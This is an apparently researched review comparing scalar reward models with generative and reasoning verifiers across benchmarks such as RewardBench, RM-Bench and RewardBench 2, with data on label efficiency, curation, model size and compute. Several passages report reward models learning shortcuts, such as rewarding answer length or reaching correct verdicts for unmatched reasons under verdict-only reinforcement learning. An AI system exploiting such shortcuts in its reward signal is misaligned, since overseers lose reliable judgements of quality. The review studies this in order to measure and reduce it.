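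The scalar model's largest reported lead, 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes, isn't a fair measure of its accuracy as a judge. By Montgomery and colleagues' timings, Heimdall could assess only one candidate, twice, in 13.8 minutes, so it seems to have had no other candidates to choose from, while the scalar model could choose among 16. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall could assess four candidates, the lead was only 2.8 points. By about 24 minutes, Heimdall was ahead even though it could assess only eight candidates to the scalar model's 32, so it is evidently the better judge of each candidate.

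Model size accounts for much of the difference in compute. Assessing each candidate once with Heimdall takes 76 times as much arithmetic as a scalar pass, but Heimdall also has 21 times as many parameters. For models of the same size, the ratio would be closer to 4. A 32-billion-parameter scalar model would have allowed a better comparison of generative and scalar verifiers, because it would still use much less compute than Heimdall and would probably be more accurate than the smaller scalar model.

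A developer can also combine scalar models with reasoning verifiers. In their survey, Liu and colleagues suggest cascaded verification for systems that handle many requests. For example, a scalar model could score 32 candidates and pass the best four to a reasoning verifier, which would assess each one 32 times. By Singhi and colleagues' formula, this would take 288 units of compute, compared with 2,048 if the reasoning verifier assessed all 32 candidates 32 times each.

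### Transfer across 14 subjects

Mathematics may be an unusually good subject for reasoning verifiers, because they can check a solution by redoing the calculation. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared scalar models and reasoning verifiers in 14 subjects, including law and health. They trained two versions of each, one that judges the whole solution and one that judges every step. All four started from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had been trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The scalar models were trained with cross-entropy, so this comparison also includes no Bradley-Terry model.

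The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten choices per question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 solutions to each question, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled the steps. QwQ-32B generated the assessments for the reasoning verifiers, and a filter removed assessments whose verdicts disagreed with the labels.

The reasoning verifier that judges whole solutions was the most accurate in Best-of-N selection. It led overall on solutions by five language models, and it wasn't notably worse than the others in any subject. The two scalar models did about equally well, and the stepwise reasoning verifier did worst. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with two smaller base models.

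They then tested the same verifiers on GPQA-Diamond, MedQA (medical exam questions) and LEXam (law exam questions). The whole-solution reasoning verifier again did best on GPQA-Diamond. In medicine and law, both reasoning verifiers clearly outperformed both scalar models. The training data already covered science, health and law, so these tests use new sources of questions but not new subjects. The medical and legal tests used solutions by only two language models because the others answered so poorly.

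For each subject, Lee and colleagues also trained all four verifiers on that subject alone and tested them on it, which gave each verifier a fourteenth of the labels on average. Compared with training on all subjects, the scalar models lost a lot of accuracy, while the reasoning verifiers lost little and even improved in some subjects.

This comparison uses the same base model and labels for both kinds of verifier, and it supports the claim that reasoning verifiers need fewer labels. However, it tests only two amounts of training data, so it doesn't give a label-equivalence ratio. QwQ-32B's assessments also gave the reasoning verifiers information that the scalar models lacked, and their base model could already reason well before it saw any labels.

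### Long solutions hurt stepwise verifiers

Hard problems tend to have long solutions, and Lee and colleagues found that length affects the four verifiers differently. For each verifier, the table gives the correlation across subjects between its gain over self-consistency and the average number of steps in a solution. It also gives the time each verifier takes to score one solution, which the reasoning verifiers assess ten times.

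| Verifier | Correlation of gain with length | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, whole solution | 0.316 | 0.0005 |
| Scalar, stepwise | −0.058 | 0.0005 |
| Reasoning, whole solution | 0.399 | 0.0571 |
| Reasoning, stepwise | −0.608 | 0.0306 |

With just 14 subjects, only the last correlation clearly differs from zero. A more detailed test, in which Lee and colleagues grouped individual solutions by length, supports it. Both stepwise verifiers lost much more accuracy on long solutions than the whole-solution verifiers did.

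A stepwise verifier rejects a solution if it judges any step wrong, so it wrongly rejects long correct solutions more often than short ones. If it has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, independently of the others, it will reject about 10% of correct five-step solutions and 45% of correct 30-step solutions. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under their assumptions, the error in a stepwise verifier's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while a whole-solution verifier's error stays below a limit that doesn't depend on length.

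Long solutions are also more likely to contain a mistake that the model later corrects. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of the solutions have a wrong step but a correct final answer. Stepwise verifiers did especially badly on these, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned more thoroughly to stop at the first error. Whole-solution verifiers did better, partly because they used the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Their accuracy fell sharply when Lee and colleagues replaced those steps with steps from other solutions.

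The stepwise reasoning verifier was also trained on too few long solutions. The filter kept an assessment only if all of its step verdicts matched the labels, which is less likely for a long solution. It left 94,156 assessments for the stepwise verifier and 171,780 for the whole-solution one. The stepwise verifier did worst in the subjects where solution lengths differed most between training and testing. Lee and colleagues tried relabelling the steps and relaxing the filter, but neither brought the lengths much closer to those in the test set or improved accuracy. The length mismatch is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the verifier's poor results.

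ThinkPRM, whose training method Lee and colleagues followed for this verifier, did transfer from mathematics to physics and code, but it learned from human step labels. The stepwise reasoning verifier also outperformed both scalar models in Best-of-N selection in Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiments, which used human step labels too. Its poor results in the other subjects may therefore come partly from the automatic labels. A reasoning verifier that judges whole solutions is the safer choice for a developer without reliable step labels, although it took about 114 times as long per solution as a scalar model.

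## When do well-trained scalar models match or beat generative ones?

Scalar models compare best with generative ones when they are trained on millions of carefully checked pairs, when the models are small, or when the test resembles the training data. A family of Bradley-Terry models trained on 26 million pairs had the clearest wins. On a shared set of about 40,000 human-labelled pairs, generative verifiers usually scored higher, though they started from a model that could already reason.

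### One human-labelled dataset, two kinds of reward model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* has 40,476 comparisons of chatbot answers: 18,638 on general requests, 8,857 on code, 8,063 in languages other than English and 4,918 on science, engineering and mathematics. Three to five people judged each pair. NVIDIA's researchers averaged the three judgements that agreed best and left ties out of training. Each label therefore combines at least three judgements, which makes it more reliable and more expensive than an ordinary preference label.

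The Bradley-Terry models start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but the verifiers had to start from a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table gives percentage accuracy on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. HelpSteer2-Preference is an older NVIDIA dataset with 9,125 comparisons.

| Training data | RM-Bench, Bradley-Terry | RM-Bench, verifier | RM-Bench, verifier with 32 votes | JudgeBench, Bradley-Terry | JudgeBench, verifier | JudgeBench, verifier with 32 votes |
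|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 78.5 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| English parts only | 79.9 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 77.1 |
| Multilingual part only | 82.4 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 69.4 | 72.3 | 76.3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 75.7 |

With a single assessment per answer, the verifier leads in every comparison but one, where the two are practically tied. Almost all of its lead on RM-Bench comes from mathematics and code. After training on the full dataset, it is about 9 points ahead in both, level in chat and slightly behind in safety.

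The Bradley-Terry model trained only on the multilingual part does better still in chat, scoring 86.2% to the verifier's 77.2%. It also scores higher on RM-Bench's hard pairs, 80.0% to 75.1%. In these pairs the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted than the right one, so a model that rewards length will fail. The Bradley-Terry model trained on the English parts does reward length. When the right answer is short, its accuracy drops from 84.6% against short wrong answers to 59.8% against long ones, while the multilingual model's drops only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

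The scalar model scored almost 4 points higher on RM-Bench when trained on a subset of 8,063 pairs than on the full 40,476. The verifier lost only 1.5 points when trained on the full set. This suggests that scalar models depend more on which pairs they learn from, although choosing the best subset by its test score exaggerates its advantage.

The two models have different base models, which is the main reason this comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. After training on HelpSteer2-Preference, the verifier scored 91.2% on RM-Bench's mathematics questions, and training on the full new dataset raised this by only 0.2 points. The same change raised the Bradley-Terry model's score from 74.1% to 82.7%. The verifier's skill in mathematics probably came almost entirely from its reasoning base model rather than from the labels.

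The choice of base model can easily produce differences of this size. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained scalar models from 40 chat models on the same preference data, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size gave a relative improvement of up to 14% on RewardBench. The base model's stage of training also matters. A Bradley-Terry model built on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9%, while one built on an instruction-tuned version scored 84.2%. That 11.3-point gap is nearly twice the 6-point lead of direct verifiers over Bradley-Terry models in the GRAM experiments, where both types shared a base model.

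### Twenty-six million curated pairs

Unlike most work on reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the standard Bradley-Terry loss in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and focused on the data. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million and trained eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The curation has two stages. In the first, annotators check a small set of pairs with the help of search engines, code execution and language models, but they have to make the final judgement themselves. These human-checked pairs serve to test a reward model that learns from pairs labelled by language models. Where that model does badly on the human-checked pairs, a program looks for similar pairs in the unchecked data. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice, the number of similar pairs it retrieves is

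$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \leq 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

This stage adds eight new pairs for each pair the model gets wrong, three for each pair it gets right with a probability of 0.7, and one for each pair it gets right with a probability of 0.95. Several language models then vote on the label of each new pair, using a prompt that includes similar examples judged by people. After eight rounds, this stage had produced about a million pairs.

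The second stage involves no people. If the best reward model from the first stage agrees with a pair's existing label, the pair stays as it is. Otherwise, the language models judge the pair again. Another filter keeps a pair when its label agrees with both a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs and either the best first-stage model or the language models.

The table compares three of the resulting models with generative ones, using scores that Liu and colleagues compiled. PPE Correctness consists of answers to questions with verifiable solutions. Dashes mark missing scores.

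| Model | Kind | Parameters | RewardBench | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama-3.1 | Bradley-Terry | 8B | 96.4 | 83.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3 | Bradley-Terry | 8B | 93.7 | 75.1 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3 | Bradley-Terry | 0.6B | 85.2 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 |
| J1-Llama | Generative | 8B | 85.7 | 59.2 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
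| J1-Llama | Generative | 70B | 93.3 | 72.9 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| EvalPlanner, from Llama-3.3 | Generative | 70B | 93.8 | – | 82.1 | 56.6 |
| RM-R1, from a distilled Qwen | Generative | 32B | 90.9 | – | 83.9 | – |

The larger Llama-based scalar model beats every generative model in the table, including some almost nine times its size, on every test. It also beats them in Best-of-N selection on RMB, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, where it scores 82.5% compared with 65.9% for the best 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. The smallest Skywork model also outscores that version of RM-R1, at 68.8%.

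The size of the win depends on the base model. The Qwen-based model of the same size was trained on the same 26 million pairs as the Llama-based one but scores 10 points lower on RM-Bench, level with J1's 70-billion-parameter version and slightly below RM-R1. Which base model works better is also unpredictable. Ahrabian and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models consistently made better reward models than Llama models of similar size, but the order is reversed with Liu and colleagues' data and a newer Qwen.

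The comparison also leaves out a stronger generative model, the verifier trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference. That verifier was trained on about 40,000 pairs and scores 78.6% on JudgeBench with 32 votes, only 1.4 points below the best 8-billion-parameter Skywork model in the table.

### More data helped only after curation

Liu and colleagues ran experiments on an early version of their dataset, with 16 million pairs, to separate the effects of quality and quantity. When they added 12 million pairs without curation, the reward model did no better than one trained on the small initial set. When they added curated pairs, accuracy rose throughout, and it rose most in the second stage, which added the most data.

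When Liu and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in pairs that had failed the checks and added these pairs to the training set, accuracy rose again. An experimental version of the Llama-based model trained with such pairs averages 88.6% on seven tests, compared with 85.8% without them. A large share of the public labels must therefore have been wrong, at least by the standard of these tests.

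Human judgement accounts for much of the benefit in the first round. Filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation improved it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Giving the language models similar human-judged examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using them without such examples, at almost no extra cost.

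The quality of each human judgement also made a large difference. In a separate experiment, the same annotators curated three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions.

| What the annotators had | Gain in average score (points) |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for that pair | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and other tools | 3.2 |

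These three sets are equal by label count, but the best-informed annotators produced eight times the gain of the least informed. Reward models trained on the three sets before curation differed by up to 0.6 points, so the difference between the gains of 0.4 and 1.1 may not be real, but the largest gain is too big to explain that way.

### Why these results can't settle label efficiency

Skywork-Reward-V2 shows that a plain Bradley-Terry model can reach very high accuracy when good labels are abundant. It doesn't show how many labels a generative verifier would need to reach the same accuracy, because Liu and colleagues trained only Bradley-Terry models on their preference pairs. The generative models in their table learned from other data, and each has a single score per test, so they have no learning curve to compare with the Bradley-Terry one.

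The scalar results give a rough learning curve, in which the model needed relatively few pairs to become competitive but many more to pull ahead. In the experiments with 16 million pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model had overtaken the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters, after training on about 290,000 pairs. The earlier model averages 73.3% on the six tests and the released model averages 86.1%, so the remaining 25 million or so pairs added at most 13 points.

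Even the figure of 290,000 pairs understates what the model needed in total, since choosing those pairs took the whole curation pipeline. Language models, not people, labelled most of the 26 million pairs, and language models also re-judged many of the pairs whose labels disagreed with the reward model's scores. A scalar model trained this way learns some of the judgement of large generative models, much as a critique-fed model gains knowledge from its critic. Here, though, the generative models run only during labelling, instead of every time the reward model is used.

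### Do only generative models improve with size?

In their paper on RM-NLHF, Wang and colleagues compare scalar and generative models of different sizes on seven test sets. They conclude that scalar models are better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gain little from being larger, while generative models improve a lot up to 32 billion. The table gives average accuracy for some of these models. The last column leaves out HelpSteer3 and LitBench (creative writing) because RM-NLHF was trained on data from the same sources.

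| Model | Kind | Parameters | All seven tests | Without HelpSteer3 and LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 v0.2 | Scalar | 8B | 68.7 | 67.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1 | Scalar | 70B | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, prompt only | Generative | 7B | 52.1 | 50.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, prompt only | Generative | 32B | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| RM-R1 | Generative | 7B | 57.6 | 56.1 |
| RM-R1 | Generative | 32B | 70.4 | 69.0 |
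| RM-NLHF | Generative | 7B | 63.4 | 60.9 |
| RM-NLHF | Generative | 32B | 73.0 | 70.5 |

The reward models in this table were trained on different data, so only part of the pattern can be due to size. About 52,800 of RM-NLHF's 164,062 pairs came from the collection of roughly 80,000 that the Skywork developers assembled for their first generation of models. At the smaller size, the generative RM-NLHF model was not more label-efficient than the Skywork model. It had about twice as many labels as that collection contains, plus human critiques, and still scored 5 points lower.

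More than half of that 5-point lead comes from RewardBench 2, where the Skywork model scores 79.1% and the 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF model scores 57.6%. The task in RewardBench 2 is to pick the best of several answers, which suits a model that scores each answer separately. The two models perform equally well on creative writing.

The weak base model also limits the small verifiers. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gets barely half of the test items right when prompted. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues applied the same training to a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which averaged 63.6%, compared with 55.5% for the distilled Qwen.

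From 7 to 32 billion parameters, the untrained model gains 14.6 points and RM-NLHF gains 9.5. Training on preference data adds 11.3 points to the smaller model but only 6.3 to the larger one. Most of what Wang and colleagues describe as better scaling therefore comes from larger base models being better judges before any training on preference labels.

The evidence that scalar models stop improving with size is weaker, because it rests on a 3-point difference between models from separate developers. When Liu and colleagues trained scalar models of several sizes on identical data, the larger models scored higher. Their Qwen3 models average 70.9%, 75.2%, 77.8% and 79.3% on seven tests as they grow from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their Llama models rise from 72.3% at 1 billion to 85.8% at 8 billion. The largest models in this series have 8 billion parameters, so scalar models may still level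 off beyond that size.

At the larger sizes, the verifier's lead depends on the choice of tests. The 32-billion-parameter RM-NLHF model is 1.1 points ahead of INF-ORM on all seven tests and 0.4 points ahead without the two familiar sources. Wang and colleagues' four scalar models each beat the RM-NLHF model on at least one of RewardBench 2 and HREF, a test of instruction following, and most beat it on both. Three of the four have 8 billion parameters.

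### Scalar baselines from 2024

All the scalar models in that comparison date from 2024, while the generative reward models appeared in 2025 and 2026. The same problem affects one of the most recent papers, *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Its reasoning verifier lists concrete differences between two answers, with quotations, and marks each one as relevant or irrelevant to quality. It then turns the relevant ones into a short list of criteria, judges both answers on each criterion and picks a winner.

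RightDiff starts from Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B and learns to imitate 50,000 structured evaluations by a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Reinforcement learning follows on 5,000 difficult pairs. For a reference evaluation with *K* points, the reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct verdict}] \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{matched points}} s$$

where *s*, between 0 and 1, measures how well a point in the verifier's assessment matches one in the reference. If the reference has four points and the verifier matches three of them with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, a correct verdict earns 0.575 and a wrong one earns nothing. Each point can be matched only once, and points beyond the reference's number don't count, so the verifier can't raise its reward with a vague remark or a very long list.

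When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict, accuracy rose slightly on RewardBench but fell from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench. The share of correct verdicts whose reasons didn't match the reference nearly doubled, to 21.6%. With the full reward, that share fell to 5.1% and RM-Bench accuracy rose to 76.1%. A generative verifier trained only on verdict labels can therefore learn shortcuts, as the Bradley-Terry models did with length.

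Chen and colleagues also claim that RightDiff beats all open-source reward models, but ArmoRM, one of their own baselines, scores higher on RewardBench. Their four scalar baselines, SteerLM-RM-70B, Eurus-RM-7B, InternLM2-7B-Reward and ArmoRM, are all from 2024. The next table adds scalar models they left out, with scores from Liu and colleagues.

| Model | Kind | Year | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
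|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RightDiff, from Qwen3-8B | Reasoning verifier | 2026 | 86.1 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| RightDiff, from Qwen3-4B | Reasoning verifier | 2026 | 84.8 | 74.1 | 79.5 |
| ArmoRM (8B), as Chen and colleagues report it | Scalar | 2024 | 90.4 | 67.7 | 79.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 2024 | 92.5 | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 2024 | 95.1 | 75.4 | 85.3 |
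| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3-0.6B | Scalar | 2025 | 85.2 | 74.4 | 79.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3-1.7B | Scalar | 2025 | 90.3 | 78.7 | 84.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 2025 | 93.7 | 82.6 | 88.2 |

The claim doesn't hold, because a scalar model with 1.7 billion parameters beats the larger RightDiff model on both tests. The scalar model built on Qwen3-8B, which is also RightDiff's base model, scores 7 points higher than RightDiff on average. Chen and colleagues knew of Skywork-Reward-V2, since they cite its paper as the source of some of their training data.

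The 2025 models were trained on far more labels than RightDiff, so comparing them with it reveals little about its label efficiency. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B is a fairer comparison because it was trained on tens of thousands of pairs, about as many as RightDiff. Its average score is 1 point higher, but that lead may not mean anything, since published RM-Bench scores for the same model can differ by 1 or 2 points between papers. RightDiff is clearly better on RM-Bench and worse on RewardBench. If RightDiff has an advantage with this many labels, it is in resistance to superficial features, which RM-Bench was built to measure.

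Old baselines were easier to justify in early 2025. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 best models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, and they saw little progress in open reward models after September 2024. In July 2025 they released stronger models. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores 12 points higher on RewardBench 2 than the 2024 Skywork model that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline. Even if a 2026 paper shows that its verifier improves on other verifiers, it can't show that generative models have overtaken scalar ones unless it includes these newer models.

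### Volume, curation, size and familiarity

The largest scalar wins come from very large training sets, but scalar models can also win with less data. The older Skywork model, trained on about 80,000 pairs, beat the 7-billion-parameter verifiers that Wang and colleagues tested. A model can also get abundant labels from earlier training, as did the preference-tuned checkpoint that gained almost nothing from critiques.

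Curation seems to matter more than volume. Adding twelve million unchecked pairs did not improve the Skywork models, and training on only the multilingual fifth of HelpSteer3-Preference gave a higher RM-Bench score than training on the whole dataset. A Bradley-Terry model learns only which answer won, so it has no direct way to distinguish a good reason for winning from an accidental one. If longer answers win more often in the training data, the model will tend to reward length. Good curation removes some of these accidental correlations before training.

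Scalar models have an advantage at small sizes because reasoning verifiers depend on an ability to reason that small models often lack. This advantage should shrink as small base models get better at reasoning. RightDiff's 4-billion-parameter version already scores higher on RM-Bench than the 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, which uses an older base model.

Scalar models also benefit from familiar test data. GRAM's Bradley-Terry baseline, for example, led the plain direct verifier only on held-out pairs from its own training source. Skywork-Reward-V2 wins on tests from many sources, but its training data also cover more than 40 sources. Liu and colleagues removed training pairs that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a test prompt. This guards against copied questions, but many similar ones probably remain. The results therefore show that the models work on a wide range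 of common requests, but not that they transfer to unfamiliar ones.

The type of question also matters. On JudgeBench, the Llama-based Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scores 76.6% on knowledge questions, while o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model prompted as a judge at its highest effort setting, scores 67.5%. The two are nearly level in mathematics, but o3-mini leads by 89.8% to 75.5% in logical reasoning and by 100% to 78.6% in coding. Working through a problem helps most when the answer can be derived, and much less when it depends on a fact the judge doesn't know.

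When scalar and generative models are equally accurate, the scalar model has the advantage of needing less computation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that a single generative assessment takes more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar score.

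## What do newer tests of generalization show about both kinds?

In newer tests, scalar reward models trained on large preference datasets do about as well as generative ones on new prompts and unusual preferences, and their rankings change less when a request is reworded. Generative models lose less confidence when answers are translated or rewritten with synonyms. However, nearly all the generative models tested are ordinary chat models given a prompt, not verifiers trained on preference labels, so these tests can't confirm or overturn the controlled comparisons on RewardBench.

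The results depend on what changes between training and use. The prompts may cover new topics, the answers may come from unfamiliar models, users may have different preferences, or the same content may be worded differently. RewardBench gives little information about each of these changes separately.

### Why RewardBench is a weak test of transfer

Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench to include out-of-distribution queries. But according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many RewardBench prompts come from the public test sets MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and LLMBar. A model's training data may therefore contain the same prompts or close copies. The evidence that such overlap raises scores is indirect. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agree less closely for other developers' models than for their own, and suggest that some developers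 may have optimized for the first version.

The answers in some RewardBench pairs differ in more than quality, which probably explains why Mahan and colleagues' Bradley-Terry model scored below chance on Reasoning. RM-Bench uses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the answers. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B drops from 92.5% on RewardBench to 71.8% on RM-Bench. RM-Bench also contains subtler errors, so style and length explain only part of the drop.

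Finally, top scores are too close to the maximum to separate good models. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model in the earlier comparison scores 96.4%, which leaves only 3.6 points for improvement. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results in policy training.

### New prompts

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots. Malik and colleagues checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used tests. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25% right instead of the 50% it would get with two answers.

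The average drop of about 20 points partly reflects the change in format, because choosing among four answers is harder than choosing between two. If a model ranks each pair correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will pick the best of four only 73% of the time. The 14 Bradley-Terry models that Malik and colleagues trained on correctly labelled data average 83% on RewardBench and 64% on RewardBench 2. If their mistakes were independent, the change in format alone would lower their average to 57%, so the new prompts may have contributed little to the drop. The models also rank in a similar order on both benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the two sets of scores.

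The next table compares the scores, in per cent, of scalar and generative models on RewardBench 2. The Instructions category covers precise requests, such as avoiding the letter u, and Focus tests whether an answer stays on topic. Ties uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

| Model | Kind | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
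|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 78.4 | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| LMUnit, from Qwen2.5-72B | Generative | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
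| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The best scalar model leads the best generative one by 2 points, although it has about a ninth as many parameters. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 12 points ahead of every scalar model here, but it is far behind the Skywork models on Focus. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each generative model, one asking it to pick the best of four answers and one asking it to grade each answer separately, and kept the better result. Grading worked poorly for some comparisons because the models often gave several answers the same grade.

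Unseen prompts don't always cover new topics. The best evidence on generalization to new topics is still the large lead of Mahan and colleagues' reasoning verifier over their Bradley-Terry model after training on UltraInteract.

### Cases on which two models disagree

A fixed test set contains many cases that all good reward models get right. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead look for cases on which two models disagree most. They took prompts from six public test sets, had a language model rewrite them to be harder and more varied, and sampled answers from a pool of 20 language models. Each reward model then scored five answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

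Because reward models use different scales, Luo and colleagues rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. If *s* is the rescaled score, the disagreement between models A and B on answers 1 and 2 is

$$\left|\left(s_A(1) - s_A(2)\right) - \left(s_B(1) - s_B(2)\right)\right|$$

Suppose reward model A scores two answers 0.8 and 0.3, while model B scores them 0.4 and 0.6. The differences are 0.5 and −0.2, so the disagreement is 0.7. For each of the 45 pairings of ten reward models, the method selects the ten cases with the largest disagreement. A judge, called the oracle, then picks the better answer in each of these 450 cases. A reward model wins a case if it agrees with the oracle and its opponent doesn't, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into a ranking.

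The competition shows how much the ranking of scalar reward models depends on the test. All ten models are scalar, so we can't tell from it how generative models would rank. Dashes mark models missing from Malik and colleagues' list of top scores.

| Reward model | Rank in the competition | Agreement with the oracle (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 91.6 | 75.8 |
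| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 74.8 | 76.7 |
| Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 3 | 65.3 | – |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 4 | 49.9 | 73.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 5 | 48.3 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 44.1 | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3-8B | 7 | 37.6 | 78.4 |
| Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | 8 | 36.7 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 24.9 | 84.1 |

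The model with the highest score on RewardBench 2 comes last in agreement with the oracle. The test compares two models at a time on cases where they prefer different answers. Only one of the two can agree with the oracle, so the ten agreement rates average 50% however good the models are. The last-place model's rate therefore doesn't mean that it ranks three quarters of ordinary answers wrongly.

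The rescaling may also affect the ranking. If a few extreme scores stretch a model's range, its other scores end up close together. The selected cases will then be mostly those in which its opponent has a strong preference, and strong preferences are more likely to be right. The three Skywork-Reward-V2 models may therefore rank low partly because of how their scores are distributed. Five runs with different prompts and answers gave similar rankings, but they all used the same procedure, so their agreement doesn't rule out a bias in it.

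The oracle is Claude Sonnet 4, a language model. On 200 of the selected cases, it agreed with the majority vote of three human researchers 94.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4-Plus agreed nearly as often. This supports using Claude as the oracle to rank scalar models. But if generative reward models were added to the competition, they might share the oracle's biases and score higher as a result, so people would have to judge at least some of their cases.

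Some of the disagreements are also matters of taste. In one example, a user asks what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers explain that mass suicide among lemmings is a myth, but the oracle picks the more comprehensive answer and a Skywork model picks the shorter one. The user didn't specify how much detail they wanted, so neither choice is clearly a failure to generalize.

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 cases selected this way and labeled by the oracle. They report a gain of 3.1 points on RewardBench 2, but the scores they list for its six parts imply a gain of only 1.2. They didn't train on 4,500 randomly chosen pairs for comparison, so it's unclear whether selecting disagreements makes labels more useful.

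### Answers from unfamiliar models

Reward models tend to favour answers by their own base model. Malik and colleagues had scalar models rank answers by eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu (a family of models derived from Llama) each ranked their own family's answers higher than the other reward models did. The bias was slight, but it remained when Malik and colleagues separated the models by training data. Earlier work they cite found a similar bias in language models used as judges. Neither result shows which kind of reward model has the larger bias.

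How a wrong answer was produced also affects how easy it is to detect. In the factuality part of RewardBench 2, some wrong answers contain mistakes that a language model made on its own, while others contain subtle errors that a model was told to add. The unprompted mistakes were harder for reward models to detect. A test that relies on deliberate errors may therefore overestimate how well a reward model will judge real answers, including those from a policy whose answers change as it trains.

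### Preferences stated in the prompt

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model can adapt to what a particular user wants. Each of its 1,097 cases has four answers that differ in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. Language models wrote a separate prompt to suit each answer. In one case about armed robbery, the prompt for a terse, formal answer asks for a precise legal definition, while the prompt for a long, casual answer asks for the crime to be explained to teenagers.

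Each answer is the best for one prompt and worse for the other three. A reward model that always prefers longer or better formatted answers therefore gets exactly half of the pairs right and picks the best of four 25% of the time. This design removes the shortcut that makes some RewardBench pairs easy.

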